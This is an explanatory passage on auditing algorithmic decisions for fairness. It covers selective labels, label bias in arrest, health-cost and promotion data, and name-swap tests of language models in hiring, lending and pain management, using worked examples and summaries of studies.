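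The design could work wherever cases go by chance to decision-makers who differ in leniency, such as loan officers who take applications in turn. A lender that applies one automated cutoff to everyone has no such variation, but it could create some by approving a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. In the first lending example, it could approve 14 of the 70 refused applicants in group b and count each five times. On average, 3 of the 14 would repay and 11 would default, so the lender would lose money on the defaults to get this information.

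### Searching for a fairer model with outcomes missing

A regulator may also want to know whether a lender could have used a fairer model without losing accuracy. Similarly, under US employment law, even a justified practice is unlawful if an alternative would meet the employer's needs with less discriminatory impact. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) study how to determine whether such an alternative exists in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*. One model beats another if it is at least as accurate for each group and at least as fair, and strictly better in at least one of these respects. The fairness-accuracy frontier consists of the models that no other model using the same inputs can beat.

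Selective labels make both the existing model's accuracy and the frontier uncertain. Liu and colleagues found a way to compare models despite this uncertainty when accuracy is measured by the share of wrong decisions and fairness means equal approval rates. A challenger does worst against the existing model if every missing outcome matches the existing model's prediction, so that everyone it would refuse would default and everyone it would approve would repay. If the challenger still makes fewer errors than the existing model in both groups, it makes fewer whatever the missing outcomes are.

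Suppose that an existing model would refuse all applicants with a certain kind of credit record, while a proposed model would approve them. The models agree about everyone else. Two equally large groups each contain 100 of these applicants, and loan officers approved some of them in the past. The table gives the figures for each group in two scenarios:

| | Officers approved 70 | Officers approved 40 |
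|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 60 | 35 |
| Defaulted | 10 | 5 |
| Outcome unknown | 30 | 60 |
| Existing model's errors if all unknowns would default | 60 | 35 |
| Proposed model's errors if all unknowns would default | 40 | 65 |

If the officers approved 70, the proposed model is more accurate for both groups no matter what the other 30 would have done. It approves 100 more people in each group, so the gap in approval rates stays the same. If the officers approved only 40, the existing model might be better, but if all 60 people with unknown outcomes would have repaid, the existing model would make 95 errors and the proposed model only 5. When no challenger passes this test, the regulator learns only that some pattern of missing outcomes would put the existing model on the frontier.

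The method also needs some known repayments and some known defaults for every combination of characteristics. It therefore can't be used on data from a lender that has always automatically refused everyone below a certain score.

If outcomes are missing at random, the data identify the whole frontier, and Liu and colleagues provide a statistical test of whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. They warn that the assumption may fail when officials rely on interviews or documents that aren't in the files. Their October 2026 draft doesn't yet apply the methods to real records, and they are still developing a test that makes no assumption about how officials chose whom to approve.

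## Checking whether the recorded outcome means the same for each group

Even if a lender approved everyone and learned every outcome, its records of those outcomes could still be wrong. An offence leads to an arrest record only if somebody reports or discovers it and an officer decides to make an arrest. Similarly, a school suspension depends partly on which teacher saw the misbehaviour and how the school responded, a performance review depends partly on the manager's opinion, and a medical bill depends partly on whether the patient could get to a doctor. If these influences differ between groups, the data have label bias, and the error carries over to any metric that uses the label.

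### Random errors and errors the model has learned

Suppose that at the company with the promotion model, group b has 500 people who do good work and 500 who do poor work. The model recommends 80% of the good workers and 20% of the others. Managers mistakenly rate a random 40% of the good workers as poor.

As with the mislabelled repayers in the first lending example, the measured true positive rate stays correct, because the 300 workers rated good are a random sample of all the good workers. But the 700 workers rated poor include 200 good ones. The model recommends 160 of those 200 and 100 of the 500 who really are poor workers, so the measured false positive rate is 260 out of 700, or 37%, instead of 20%.

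Now suppose the 200 misrated workers all work part-time and managers rated them as poor because of it. A model trained on the ratings treats good part-time workers like people who do poor work and recommends only 20% of them, while still recommending 80% of the good full-time workers.

| Group b | Random errors: actual | Random errors: measured | Learned errors: actual | Learned errors: measured |
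|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 56% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 37% | 20% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 48% | 74% | 63% |
| Recommendation rate | 50% | 50% | 38% | 38% |

If group a has correct ratings, the same mix of workers as group b, and true and false positive rates of 80% and 20%, the random errors make the groups' false positive rates appear to differ by 17 points when they are equal. With the learned errors, the model appears to satisfy equalized odds, but good workers in group b are 24 points less likely than those in group a to get a recommendation. Comparing recommendation rates correctly shows a 12-point gap between the groups but doesn't explain what causes it.

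Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, give a formula that fits the learned errors. With e for the share of true positives that the records list as negative:

Actual true positive rate = (1 − e) × measured true positive rate + e × measured false positive rate

For group b this is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20%, or 56%. By the same formula, if a model satisfies equalized odds on the recorded labels, the hidden gap in true positive rates equals the difference in e between the groups times the difference between the measured true and false positive rates. Here that is 0.4 × 60, or 24 points. The hidden gap grows as the model gets better at predicting the recorded labels, errors included.

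The formula assumes that among people with the same recorded label, the model's predictions are unrelated to the true outcome. This holds for the part-time workers but not when the errors are random, where the formula would give 63% instead of 80%. Wang and colleagues present the formula for errors that are random among people in the same group with the same true outcome, but it generally fails in that case. An auditor should therefore use it only with some reason to think the model has learned the errors.

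Their experiment doesn't depend on the formula. They flipped 30% of women's labels in the Adult income data and trained a model to have equal true positive rates for women and men. Accuracy for men, whose labels they hadn't changed, fell from 80% to 73%, and the men's false positive rate rose from 47% to 84%.

Giving a model more information may make it worse if that information helps it learn the errors in the recorded outcome. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) simulated a city in which police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily. Adding neighbourhood to a model's inputs improved its predictions of arrest, but in some versions of the simulation it made predictions of offending less accurate. In those versions, an auditor who tested both models against arrests would choose the one that was worse at predicting offending.

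### Arrests and offences

In *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) estimated how much this matters for four risk scores in current use. They used arrest records from Harris County, Texas, to compare the scores of Black and white people of the same sex and similar age who had similar numbers of arrests for each type of offence. Black people's scores were higher by only 0.5% to 2.8% of each score's range.

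Zilka and colleagues then repeated the comparison using estimated offences instead of arrests. The number of offences is the number of arrests divided by the share of offences that lead to an arrest. If police make arrests for 10% of one group's offences and 5% of another's, two arrests imply 20 offences in the first group and 40 in the second. They estimated these shares from two national surveys, one in which people reported their own drug use and drunk driving and one in which victims reported crimes against them. They then distributed the estimated unrecorded offences among the people in the Harris County data. Among people with similar estimated offending, the gap was 4.5 to 11.0 points.

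These offence histories are partly synthetic because nobody knows who committed the unrecorded offences, and arrest rates in Harris County may differ from national rates. The range is best read as an indication of how much a comparison based on arrests could miss.

Arrests do not always overstate Black people's offending. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender. Within states, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape, but they generally arrested white offenders at higher rates for robbery and assault, mainly because arrest rates were lower in places where more of the offenders were Black. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put fewer resources into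 less serious violence against Black victims, or that Black communities may be less willing to cooperate with police after a history of discrimination.

After adjustment for the circumstances of each crime, even the direction of the association between race and arrest depended on which crimes the study included. An auditor who corrected all arrests by a single factor could therefore make some of the labels worse. Without outside data on offending, the auditor can still calculate how different the arrest rates would have to be to overturn a finding. The study also includes only incidents known to police, so it can't measure bias in which crimes people report.

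### Health spending as a stand-in for illness

In medicine, researchers have compared a biased label with something closer to the true outcome. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to select patients for a programme of extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The algorithm uses a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs the following year. At the hospital they studied, patients with scores above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme, and doctors considered enrolling those above the 55th.

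The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015:

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The algorithm was well calibrated against costs, meaning that people with the same score had about the same average costs whatever their race. But calibration is not reassuring when the label is biased. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found in simulations that a model stayed calibrated against the recorded label no matter how biased it became.

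The algorithm was badly biased when measured against illness. Black patients at the threshold for automatic enrolment had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score, because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to get care even with insurance, and that distrust of the health system or doctors' bias may also contribute.

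To see how this affected enrolment, they simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models in the same way on different labels and looked at the top 3% of scores from each:

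| Label used in training | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three labels are plausible measures of who would benefit from the programme, and the models' overall performance was fairly similar, but changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. When it worked with the researchers to predict an index combining health and costs, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with the same scores fell by 84%.

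Obermeyer and colleagues could find the bias because they linked the scores to medical records containing diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure readings, which gave them a measure of health other than cost. An auditor with only scores and costs would have concluded that the algorithm was unbiased.

The number of chronic conditions may have label bias too, because people who seldom see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. That would probably make the true gap larger than the measured one. Like the diagnoses, the laboratory results showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score, with more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

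Whether cost is a biased label also depends on what the prediction is for. For an insurer that only wants to forecast its spending, cost is the true outcome. Here it was a biased label because the programme was supposed to find people with complex health needs.

### What a second measure can establish

Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, used causal graphs to work out when one imperfect measure can reveal bias in another. They studied the test Obermeyer and colleagues used on the algorithm, which checks whether people with the same score have the same average outcome in each group. Whether this test can reveal bias depends on whether the true outcome affects the measure or the measure affects the true outcome.

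Some measures are effects of the true outcome, as when illness leads to a diagnosis. Such a measure is unbiased if it is unrelated to group among people with the same true outcome. Other measures are causes of the true outcome, as when high blood pressure leads to a later stroke. Such a measure is unbiased if the true outcome is unrelated to group among people with the same value of the measure.

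| Measure | If groups with the same score differ on the measure | If they do not differ |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased effect of the true outcome | They also differ on the true outcome | Inconclusive without further assumptions |
| Unbiased cause of the true outcome | Inconclusive without further assumptions | They do not differ on the true outcome |
| Biased | Inconclusive | Under further assumptions, they differ on the true outcome |

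If diagnoses are an unbiased effect of illness, the extra chronic conditions among Black patients show a real difference in health. If diagnoses had not differed, the algorithm might still have been biased, because a crude measure can hide a gap. In simulations, a model trained on a biased label showed no gap on that label but did show one on the true outcome and on two unbiased measures of it. The gap was smaller on the noisier measure. The further assumptions in the table are similar to faithfulness, which rules out effects that exactly cancel each other.

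Mhasawade and colleagues then trained a model to predict costs without using race, on a synthetic dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. Among patients at the 55th percentile of the model's scores, white patients had higher costs than Black patients, which might look like bias against white patients. Adding race to the inputs removed this gap but widened the gap in chronic conditions between Black and white patients with the same score, because the model could now account for the lower spending on Black patients. A developer with only cost data would have seen the change as an improvement.

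This approach requires at least one unbiased measure, and Mhasawade and colleagues say it is unclear how to identify a biased label without one. They had to assume that their measure of chronic conditions was unbiased. A second measure doesn't help much if it has the same source of error as the first. Convictions and arrests, for example, both leave out offences that the police never discovered, so an auditor learns little about offending from finding that they agree.

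### Finding wrong labels without a trusted reference

When there is no second measure, some researchers look for wrong labels inside the dataset itself. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, the study in which the measured gap between groups shrank while the true gap tripled, also tested one such method, confident learning. The researchers trained a model on most of the images, used it to predict the labels of the rest, and repeated this with different images held out until every image had a prediction. They then flagged each pixel where the model confidently predicted a different label from the recorded one.

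In the celebrity photographs, the labelled regions were shrunk for some of the women and left unchanged for the men. The flagged share for women rose from 3.1% when no labels were shrunk to 9.3% when a quarter of the women's labels were shrunk and 15.0% when half were. For men it stayed at about 3%. The method also showed that the women's regions were too small rather than too large, which could not be determined from the measured gap.

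When all the women's labels were wrong, however, the signal weakened because the model had learned to reproduce the errors. In a set of medical images, before anyone had added errors, the method flagged 27.2% of the images of darker skin and 13.9% of those of lighter skin. Either the original labels were worse for darker skin or those images were harder to label, and the method can't distinguish between these explanations.

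Another approach uses influence functions, which estimate how a model's error on one example would change if a particular training example had more weight. If giving a training example more weight makes the model worse on examples it misclassifies, the training example may have the wrong label. *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions* (Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli, 2026) tested this on handwritten digits by relabelling 20% of the nines as fours. At one threshold, the method flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels and 0.4% of the correct ones.

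It worked less well on chest X-rays, where they had labelled 20% of the cases of one lung condition as healthy. Mislabelled images tended to have higher scores, but many correctly labelled images also had high scores. For one misclassified X-ray they examined, only three of the ten most harmful training images had wrong labels.

These experiments don't show that influence functions can find label errors without a trusted reference. Jørgensen and colleagues changed only the training labels and calculated influence on the test images that the model misclassified. They needed correct test labels to identify those images. If the test labels had the same bias, some of the model's correct predictions would count as mistakes, and the method could flag the correctly labelled training images that had led to them. The errors introduced into the training labels were also random. Confident learning and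 influence functions both work best when wrong labels stand out from a pattern that the model has learned correctly, so they are weakest in the case of the part-time workers, where the errors follow a pattern that the model learns.

### Inferring the decision each person deserved

Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, try to recover the correct labels from assumptions about how unfairness arises. Their "desert decision" is the one a person deserves on the basis of their actions, effort or ability. Nobody observes it, and the recorded decision may differ from it. They illustrate the method with an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who answered job advertisements with fictitious CVs randomly given Black-sounding or white-sounding names.

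Suppose that employers call back applicants at these invented rates:

| | Ordinary CV | Strong CV |
|---|---|---|
| White-sounding name | 28% | 55% |
| Black-sounding name | 12% | 30% |

Zhang and colleagues make three main assumptions:

1. Equal desert: among applicants with the same qualifications, the deserved decision is unrelated to race.
2. One-sided unfairness: employers never call back a Black applicant who doesn't deserve it and never reject a white applicant who does.
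3. An outside signal: some variable, here the strength of the CV, predicts who deserves a callback but doesn't affect how unfairly employers treat people.

Let τ be the share of applicants with a given type of CV who deserve a callback, α the share of deserving Black applicants whom employers reject, and β the share of undeserving white applicants whom they call back. Then for each type of CV:

Callback rate for Black applicants = τ × (1 − α)

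Callback rate for white applicants = τ + (1 − τ) × β

Discrimination lowers the Black callback rate by the same factor for ordinary and strong CVs. The observed rates are 12% and 30%, so strong CVs must deserve a callback 30/12, or 2.5, times as often as ordinary ones. Favouritism likewise lowers the white rejection rate by a single factor for both kinds of CV. The observed rates are 72% for ordinary CVs and 45% for strong ones, so the undeserving share among strong CVs must be 45/72, or 62.5%, of the share among ordinary ones. Only deserving shares of 20% for ordinary CVs and 50% for strong ones meet both conditions. Employers therefore reject 40% of deserving Black applicants and call back 10% of undeserving white ones.

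All three assumptions are necessary because without them there are 12 unknown probabilities and only four callback rates. Equal desert removes two unknowns, one-sided unfairness removes four, and the outside signal removes another two, which leaves four equations with four unknowns.

The data can contradict these assumptions but can't confirm them. If they hold, white applicants must have callback rates at least as high as Black applicants with the same type of CV, and a stronger CV must move both groups' rates in the same direction. The invented figures pass both checks, but they are also consistent with employers overlooking 10% of deserving white applicants. In that case, the deserving shares would be 22.5% and 56%, and employers would reject 47% of deserving Black applicants instead of 40%.

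One-sided unfairness is doubtful because busy employers overlook good applicants of every race. Zhang and colleagues find it compelling in this experiment because Bertrand and Mullainathan saw no sign of reverse discrimination, but that doesn't mean every deserving white applicant gets a callback. The outside signal is more plausible, though not certain. Employers never saw the researchers' rating of each CV, but they saw many of the honours and skills behind it and might discriminate less against applicants who have them.

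In simulations where the assumptions held, the method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true amount of unfairness about 95% of the time. When employers broke the one-sided rule in 10% of the relevant cases, that share fell to about 84%. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend testing how much the results change as each assumption fails.

In the real data, employers called back 9.65% of applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 1.6% of all 4,870 decisions differed from the deserved one, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.9% to 2.4%. They found almost no favouritism towards white applicants. With β near zero, the deserved decision under the formula is in effect the one a white applicant would have received. The estimate is therefore the 3.2-point gap in callbacks multiplied by the share of applicants with Black-sounding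 names, which is one half, and it comes almost entirely from the random assignment of names.

The method also estimates where the discrimination occurred. In one group of 100 to 200 applications, nearly all for sales representative jobs, employers rejected an estimated 60% of deserving Black applicants. Zhang and colleagues suggest that jobs with a lot of customer contact may leave more room for discrimination.

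## Changing the input and querying the system again

The experiment with fictitious CVs in the previous section needed no adjustment for confounders, because the researchers assigned names to CVs at random. An auditor can test an algorithm even more directly, by running the same CV through the model twice with only the name changed and comparing the two decisions. This test doesn't work on employers, because someone who has read a CV can't read it afresh with a different name at the top.

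The two runs use files that are identical except for the changed input, so income, schooling or experience can't explain a difference in the result. The auditor needs access to the system and control over its inputs, but not a causal graph or the ignorability assumption. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, a single pair of runs shows exactly how the change affects the output for that file.

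### From employers to algorithms

Researchers had been sending matched applications to employers in the United Kingdom since about 1970. Bertrand and Mullainathan, in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), used the method in Boston and Chicago. They adapted real CVs from job websites and sorted them into higher and lower quality. They searched Massachusetts birth records for names much more common in one racial group than in the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race they associated with each name, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which many people did not recognise as distinctively Black.

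They answered most advertisements with four CVs, two of each quality, and gave a Black-sounding name to one of each pair at random. These were the callback rates:

| | White-sounding name | Black-sounding name | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,870 CVs | 9.65% | 6.45% | 3.2 points |
| Lower-quality CVs | 8.50% | 6.19% | 2.3 points |
| Higher-quality CVs | 10.79% | 6.70% | 4.1 points |

A White-sounding name raised the chance of a callback about as much as eight extra years of experience did. Better credentials helped applicants with White-sounding names but had no statistically significant effect for the other applicants.

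The experiment measured employers as a group and revealed little about any one of them. Each employer received at most four CVs, which differed in content as well as in name. Of the 1,323 advertisements, 111 led to more callbacks for White-sounding names and 46 led to more for Black-sounding names, and some of the differences in each direction could be due to chance. By contrast, an auditor of an algorithm can send thousands of applications to a single system.

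### Running the test on a language model

Language models, which generate text in response to a written request or prompt, can respond to a name even if nobody gave them a separate field for race or sex. They also complicate the test, because many of them answer an identical request differently each time. The procedure below mostly follows Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, who tested decisions about hiring, lending and emergency care:

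1. Write base cases that contain no hint of race or sex. Morla and colleagues used 48 short profiles without names, pronouns, ages or locations. Borderline cases are the most informative, because a slight change in the model's judgement can change the decision.
2. Choose several cues for each group, such as five names for Black women and five for White men, so that no result depends on one name.
3. Give every case a name from every group, choosing at random among that group's names.
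4. Send each version as a separate request, so that the model can't see the comparison, and send each one at least twice.
5. Subtract one group's score from the other's within each case, and average the differences over all the cases.

The last step works because the score of case s with a name from group g in run r has four parts:

Score = μ + α(s) + β(g) + ε(s, g, r)

Here μ is the overall average, α(s) is the strength of the case, β(g) is the effect of the group's names, and ε is noise that varies from run to run. Both versions of a case have the same α(s), so subtraction removes it and leaves the difference between the two name effects, plus noise.

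Suppose that a model scores four job applications out of 100, twice under each name:

| Application | White-sounding name | Black-sounding name | Difference between averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82, 86 | 80, 82 | 3 |
| 2 | 55, 61 | 58, 60 | −1 |
| 3 | 74, 76 | 70, 72 | 4 |
| 4 | 40, 44 | 38, 42 | 2 |

The estimated effect is 2 points in favour of White-sounding names. The four differences have a standard deviation of 2.2, so the standard error is 2.2/√4 = 1.1. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.4 to 5.4 points, so the data are compatible with no effect.

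A randomisation test reaches the same conclusion without assuming that the noise follows a bell curve. If names had no effect, each of the four differences was equally likely to have had the opposite sign. Of the 16 possible combinations of signs, 4 give an average of at least 2 points in either direction, so the p-value is 0.25. With four applications it could never fall below 2 in 16, or 0.125, however biased the model was. Running the same four applications more often would reduce the noise but wouldn't change this limit. To detect an effect half as large as the standard deviation of the noise, Morla and colleagues recommend 36 cases with three runs each.

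### Telling a difference from noise

In the example, two runs of an identical request differ by 3.25 points on average. Auditors call this variation the noise floor. An effect smaller than the noise floor can still be real if it recurs across many cases, and a large spread between groups can come entirely from noise.

Morla and colleagues mistook noise for bias in an earlier draft. For each case, they compared the gap between the highest and lowest scores among six groups with the gap between two runs of the same request. The first gap was about 2.4 times as large as the second, which they read as substantial bias. But the highest and lowest of six random numbers are usually further apart than two random numbers. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the expected gap is 2.53σ for six draws and 1.13σ for two, so the ratio is about 2.25 even when names have no effect.

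Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If a model approves a certain application in 10% of runs regardless of the applicant's name, two runs disagree 18% of the time, but six runs include both an approval and a rejection 47% of the time. The right baseline for comparing six groups is therefore six runs of the same request.

With this corrected, Morla and colleagues analysed 7,909 decisions by three models from the developer Anthropic and one small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. They tested 34 combinations of model, type of decision and prompt wording. After correction for multiple testing, four combinations, all in hiring, showed a consistent difference between the groups. In all four, applications with White men's names scored lowest, 1.4 to 2.7 points below the highest-scoring group on a 100-point scale. One model advanced 50% of applications with White men's names and 65% of those with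 Black women's names, a ratio of 0.77.

This is the reverse of the pattern among employers in Boston and Chicago, but the evidence for the direction is weaker than the evidence for a difference, because the test shows that the six groups differ but not which one differs from the others. Five names per group are also too few to separate the effect of a group from the effects of individual names.

### What a name conveys besides race

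Morla and colleagues also asked four models and ten volunteers what they associated with each of the 30 names when it appeared alone. All of them always identified the intended race. The volunteers rated Black-sounding names as lower-status 56% of the time, while one model did so 93% of the time and another never did. No model or volunteer rated a White-sounding name as lower-status. The volunteers also found Black-sounding names less familiar (3.0 out of 5, against 3.9 or 4.0 for the others), and they judged people with Hispanic names to be foreign-born in 95% of ratings.

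A difference in callback rates between names is a response to everything the names convey, including class and familiarity as well as race. To look for a class effect, Bertrand and Mullainathan used birth records to compare the education of mothers who had chosen each name, and found little relationship between the mothers' education and callback rates. *Testing discrimination in practice* notes that the debate over what employers were reacting to has continued.

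Models can associate a name with status without that association affecting their decisions. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested eight language models on Chilean surnames, some of which are concentrated in wealthy parts of Santiago. When the models guessed people's schools and universities from their surnames, seven of the eight gave people with elite surnames a clearly higher chance of having attended a high-status institution than people with common surnames. The largest difference was 62 percentage points.

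The models then scored applications for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid that were identical except for the surname. For five of the models, the results ruled out an effect of elite surnames larger than 0.1 standard deviations in either direction. The other three gave imprecise or borderline results. The strength of a model's associations did not reliably predict the effect on its decisions, although eight models are too few to measure that relationship well.

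The status ratings in *AgentFairBench* neither establish nor rule out that class explains its hiring results. Separating the effects of race and class would take a different experiment, with names that differ in perceived race but match in perceived status.

### Different cues for the same group

Names are only one way to signal race or sex. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared four: a first name, an explicit statement such as "User is a Black male", an earlier conversation with a user from the group, and, for race only, a request rewritten in African American English. They sent 14.8 million prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2, asking for advice about health care, salaries and the law. The right answer never depended on the user's race or sex.

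In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two cues for race gave statistically distinguishable results in opposite directions, and the same was true for gender. An auditor who used only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of bias in 32% of cases for race and 23% for gender. The majority isn't necessarily right, so these percentages measure inconsistency between cues, not error.

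One reason for the inconsistency is that the cues convey race to the models with very different clarity. Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to infer the user's race from the same prompts. The table shows how often they answered "Black" when the cue was meant to signal a Black user:

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 99% | 99% |
| Dialect | 15% | 10% |
| First name | 5% to 11% | 9% to 36% |
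| Earlier conversation | Under 2% | Under 2% |

The models in the *AgentFairBench* test identified race from names every time, but they were given full names on their own. Here the models were given only a first name, attached to a longer request, and could answer "unknown". If a name has no effect on a decision, this may be because the model inferred little from the name in that setting.

Cues also change other things about a prompt. An earlier conversation makes it longer, and dialect changes the wording of the request. OLMo 2 never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect produced larger disparities in its answers than in those of the other two models. Those disparities were still at most 8%, so some of the reversals between cues probably involve small effects. The dialect test also has no White counterpart, because it compares African American English with standard English,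 which people of every race write.

Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several cues that real users provide and reporting the result for each. Names are an obvious choice for a system that screens CVs, while dialect and earlier conversations matter more for a chatbot.

### When the test itself changes the result

An earlier benchmark on charitable aid reported that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of these applicants when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They asked models to rate single applications, to accept or reject them, and to rank them in groups of four, and found no reversal.

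Vohra and Ravikiran found that some formats reveal nothing about bias. When the four applications differed only in the names, or only in a hobby or neighbourhood, the models ranked them as equal every time. In another set of rankings, the researchers therefore used applications of different quality and rotated which group had the strongest one, so that the effect of race could appear across many rankings.

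In those rankings, the application listed first gained 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049. The difference between the two could easily be chance, so the order of the applications mattered about as much as any demographic effect in the study. If an audit happened to list one group first more often, the effect of order could look like demographic bias.

Confounding can also return through a design mistake, because changing the input removes it only if every group gets the same cases. In a side test with reworded instructions, Black-sounding names seemed to lower ratings by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. Vohra and Ravikiran traced this to their schedule for assigning names, which had accidentally put Black-sounding names on weaker applications. Under the original instructions, those applications averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for the ones with White-sounding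 names. When they compared names on the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points.

### What a finding of no difference establishes

Clinicians in the United States give Black and other minority patients less pain treatment than white patients. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested whether language models do the same. They collected 58,080 responses from 17 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen, and ran some models with different settings, for a total of 24 configurations.

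The models rated patients' pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give opioids. The researchers used six cases of their own and 50 that a clinician had written for an earlier study. Each patient appeared as a man and as a woman of each of four races, identified by either a label or a name. The researchers compared the other versions of each case with the one in which the patient was a White man.

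None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction across the whole study. When Young and Matthews corrected only within each configuration, six remained, and all six were higher pain ratings or more opioids for Black patients. A result that isn't significant can still leave room for a real difference, so they also calculated how large a difference the data could rule out. For the clinician's 50 cases, the widest margins were:

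| Outcome | Largest difference still compatible with the data |
|---|---|
| Pain rating | 0.25 points out of 10 |
| Share offered an opioid | 16 percentage points |
| Share given the high dose | 16 percentage points |

This is good evidence that the models rated pain almost equally in these cases, but much weaker evidence about opioids, where a difference of several percentage points would matter to patients. In 9 of the 17 configurations that answered these cases with explicit labels, the model offered an opioid to White men at least 95% of the time, so the cases may have been too clear-cut to reveal a difference.

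The precision of Vohra and Ravikiran's estimates also varied by task. In hiring, additional data let them rule out a penalty for Black-sounding names larger than 0.05 ranking positions. Their test could not reliably detect effects smaller than 0.13 positions in lending or 0.23 positions in triage.

An example from Young and Matthews shows why one name per group isn't enough. In their own six cases, one model rated other patients' pain 0.13 points higher on average than Greg Baker's, but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. An auditor who used only the name "Greg Baker" could have mistaken a reaction to that name for a small bias against White men.

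The responses also varied far more between models than between patients. With explicit labels, one model gave White men the high opioid dose in 6% of responses and another did so in 93%. Testing one model with one set of settings is therefore a poor guide to what another will do.

### Why an audit and a real disparity can disagree

A name-swap test identifies the average effect of the name on one system's output, for the cases and wording the auditor chose. A pilot for the pain study shows how the choice of cases can keep a test from detecting bias. When a case included the patient's own pain rating, two of the four models repeated that number every time and the other two usually did, and the patient's identity made almost no difference. Young and Matthews removed the ratings from the main study because a copied number can't reveal bias in a model's own assessment.

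Real medical records contain such ratings. If hospital staff wrote down lower ratings for Black patients than for other patients in the same pain, a model that copied those ratings would pass the disparity on. Changing the patient's name in the record would not change the model's output, so the audit would miss the disparity.

The test can miss biased labels in the same way. The promotion model learned managers' errors about part-time workers, and the health-care algorithm predicted costs. Both put one group at a disadvantage, but neither model's output depends on group membership itself, so changing a person's group in the file would not change the output.

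*Testing discrimination in practice* describes most such experiments as tests of blindness, which check whether a decision-maker uses the attribute directly. Like the car-bargaining study, they hold proxies for race constant, so by the chapter's reasoning they probably understate the disparities people face.

An audit can also find bias where the records show none. Two invented lenders illustrate both kinds of disagreement:

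| | First lender | Second lender |
|---|---|---|
| Strong files approved, White-sounding name | 80% | 80% |
| Strong files approved, Black-sounding name | 70% | 80% |
| Weak files approved, White-sounding name | 40% | 40% |
| Weak files approved, Black-sounding name | 30% | 40% |
| White applicants with strong files | 50% | 75% |
| Black applicants with strong files | 75% | 25% |
| Gap when only the name changes | 10 points | 0 points |
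| Gap in actual approval rates | 0 points | 20 points |

At the first lender, the model penalises Black-sounding names, but Black applicants have stronger files than other applicants, perhaps because Black people with weaker files expected a refusal and never applied. Both groups have a 60% approval rate, so someone who looked only at the records would miss the penalty.

At the second lender, the name makes no difference and the whole gap in approvals comes from the files. Those files may be weaker because the applicants are less able to repay, or because earlier lenders unfairly denied them credit. Neither the name swap nor the approval gap can show which.

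For applicants with names typical of their group, the two measurements fit together in one equation:

Gap in approvals = gap if every file had a White-sounding name + effect of names on Black applicants' files

The first lender would approve 60% of white applicants and 70% of Black applicants if every file had a white-sounding name. The first term is therefore −10 points and the second is 10 points, which add up to zero. At the second lender, the terms are 20 and 0. An auditor with access to real applications can calculate both terms by running each file again under a different name. Addresses, schools and other details in a real file may still signal race, so the second term measures only the effect of the name.

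The auditor could also run the real files with the names removed. *Testing discrimination in practice* calls this testing the impact of blinding and gives the example of a journal that hides authors' names from randomly chosen reviewers. This test changes the procedure instead of inventing applicants of another race, and so avoids the question of whether race can be a cause.

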